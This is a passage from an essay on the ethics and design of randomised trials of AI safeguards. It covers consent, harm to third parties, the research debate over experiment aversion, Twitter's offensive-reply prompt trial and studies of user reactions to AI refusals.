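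Consent is another difficulty. According to *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication*, users of social media platforms don't consent to A/B tests and rarely know about them. The risk is usually minimal, but the paper suggests getting consent or explaining the test afterwards if the topic is sensitive or the test might seem manipulative. A developer could ask users to opt in to trials of safeguards. This might work for studying people in distress or security professionals, but it would be less useful for studying misuse, since few attackers would volunteer and those who did might behave differently.

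Even if every user consented to the trial, the people most at risk from misuse would not have. If an account under W produces malware, for example, the victims may never learn that there was a trial. Patients in a drug trial mostly take the risks themselves, so medical rules about consent aren't enough here. The developer can limit the danger to third parties by using only safeguards that it would accept for all eligible requests, and by excluding the riskiest requests from the trial.

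Another objection is that random assignment is unfair. *Towards ethical good practice in cash transfer trials and their evaluation* argues that randomisation treats equal people unequally, and that it is hard to justify giving money to only one of two equally poor households. In trials in Kenya and South Africa, some people who received nothing thought this was unfair. A customer who pays the same as others but keeps getting answers from a weaker model might feel the same way. However, routers already treat similar users differently whenever their requests fall on opposite sides of a threshold.

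The main argument for trials is that using an untested safeguard also exposes people to risk. *Terracotta*, a paper on a tool for classroom research, points out that a teacher who tries something new is running an uncontrolled experiment, which carries the same risk of worse teaching for the pupils as a controlled one. Michelle Meyer, who studies research ethics, goes further in a set of slides (Meyer, 2019), arguing that organisations such as health systems, businesses and governments often have an ethical obligation to experiment, because they can randomise and should find out what their policies do.

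In the invented log, if the developer wrongly concluded from raw rates that S was harmful and switched everyone to W, this would cause 590 more harmful exchanges per 100,000 requests than using S for everyone. A trial that could prevent this mistake would cause about 23. This is a strong argument for running a trial when the harms are ordinary, but not when they are catastrophic, because a trial able to detect a halving of their rate would have to allow about 24 catastrophes that S would have prevented. For catastrophic harms, developers need proxies, or tests in which hired experts attempt harmless substitutes for the dangerous task under a randomly assigned safeguard.

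### Public objections to experiments

People may object to a trial even when both options seem acceptable. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies on nine subjects, with 5,873 participants. People often approved of giving everyone policy A or giving everyone policy B, but disapproved of a randomised experiment to find out which was better. In one scenario, a hospital director wanted to remind doctors how to prevent deadly infections, and used posters, badges, or an experiment that compared the two.

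Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) dispute this interpretation in *Experimentation Aversion*. They give the example of a dessert that contains either dairy or peanuts. If 30% of people can't have dairy and a different 30% can't have peanuts, 30% will object to each dessert, but 60% will object to an experiment that uses both, even though none of them minds experiments as such.

To allow for this, they compared the rating of each experiment with an estimate of the rating each person would have given their less-liked policy. Different people had rated the two policies in the original studies, so for the reanalysis they had to estimate how closely one person's two ratings would agree. Across seven of the nine scenarios, the averages were almost equal, at 3.48 for the experiments and 3.44 for the less-liked policies. They had other doubts about the remaining two scenarios. In the hospital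 scenario, only the description of the experiment showed that the director had two ways to prevent deaths and was denying one of them to some patients.

Meyer's group responded with a second paper, *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare* (Heck, Chabris and colleagues, 2020), whose title is its conclusion. Mazar and colleagues later called the aversion neither generalisable nor robust. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) replied in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* that Mazar's team had reproduced the original effect in its direct replication, and had changed the scenarios in several ways in the six studies testing whether it generalised.

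Both sides' findings suggest that a developer should avoid any safeguard that people would reject on its own. If Meyer and her colleagues are right, it should also expect some objections to a trial of two acceptable safeguards, and explain in advance why it doesn't know which is better. A developer may be tempted to skip the trial to avoid the argument. *Strengthening research preparedness for crises* reports that Norwegian government agencies found it easier to introduce a programme on a large scale, even when its effects were uncertain, than to phase it in so that researchers could study it.

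### A trial on Twitter and studies of AI refusals

Twitter ran a randomised trial of a mild safeguard. If a classifier flagged a reply as offensive before it was posted, the user saw a prompt suggesting that they reconsider. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) reports the results for 219,052 users over six weeks. Twitter randomised accounts rather than individual replies, so a user in the control group could not get a prompt by trying again.

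Users in the prompted group posted 6.4% fewer offensive replies than those in the control group. Some of the reduction came from users who revised or abandoned a reply after seeing the prompt, and prompted users also wrote fewer offensive tweets later. The prompt may have had more effect on frequent offenders, but the paper gives two different figures for this. Its text reports a 20% reduction in the number of users who wrote five or more tweets that qualified for a prompt, while the figures in its table give 12.9%.

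The same classifier triggered the prompts and measured the outcome, so a user who switched to an insult it didn't detect would count as a success. Users in the two groups could also reply to each other. If the prompts made some conversations calmer, the control group may have benefited too, which would make the measured difference too small.

The trial was easier to justify than one that removed a safeguard against serious harm, because prompted users could still post what they had written and the control group used Twitter as it had worked before. However, the researchers describe only an internal review, and the people who received the offensive replies had no say in the trial.

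For AI systems, *RAW* cites two small controlled studies in which participants rated their reactions to refusals on a scale. Wester and colleagues (2024) had about 105 participants, and Zheng and colleagues (2025) had about 480. Such studies can show which wording of a refusal annoys people least, at little risk to anyone, but they don't measure what users do next or whether a refusal prevents harm. A trial like Twitter's could measure both for a fallback, if the developer included only requests for which either model's answer was acceptable.
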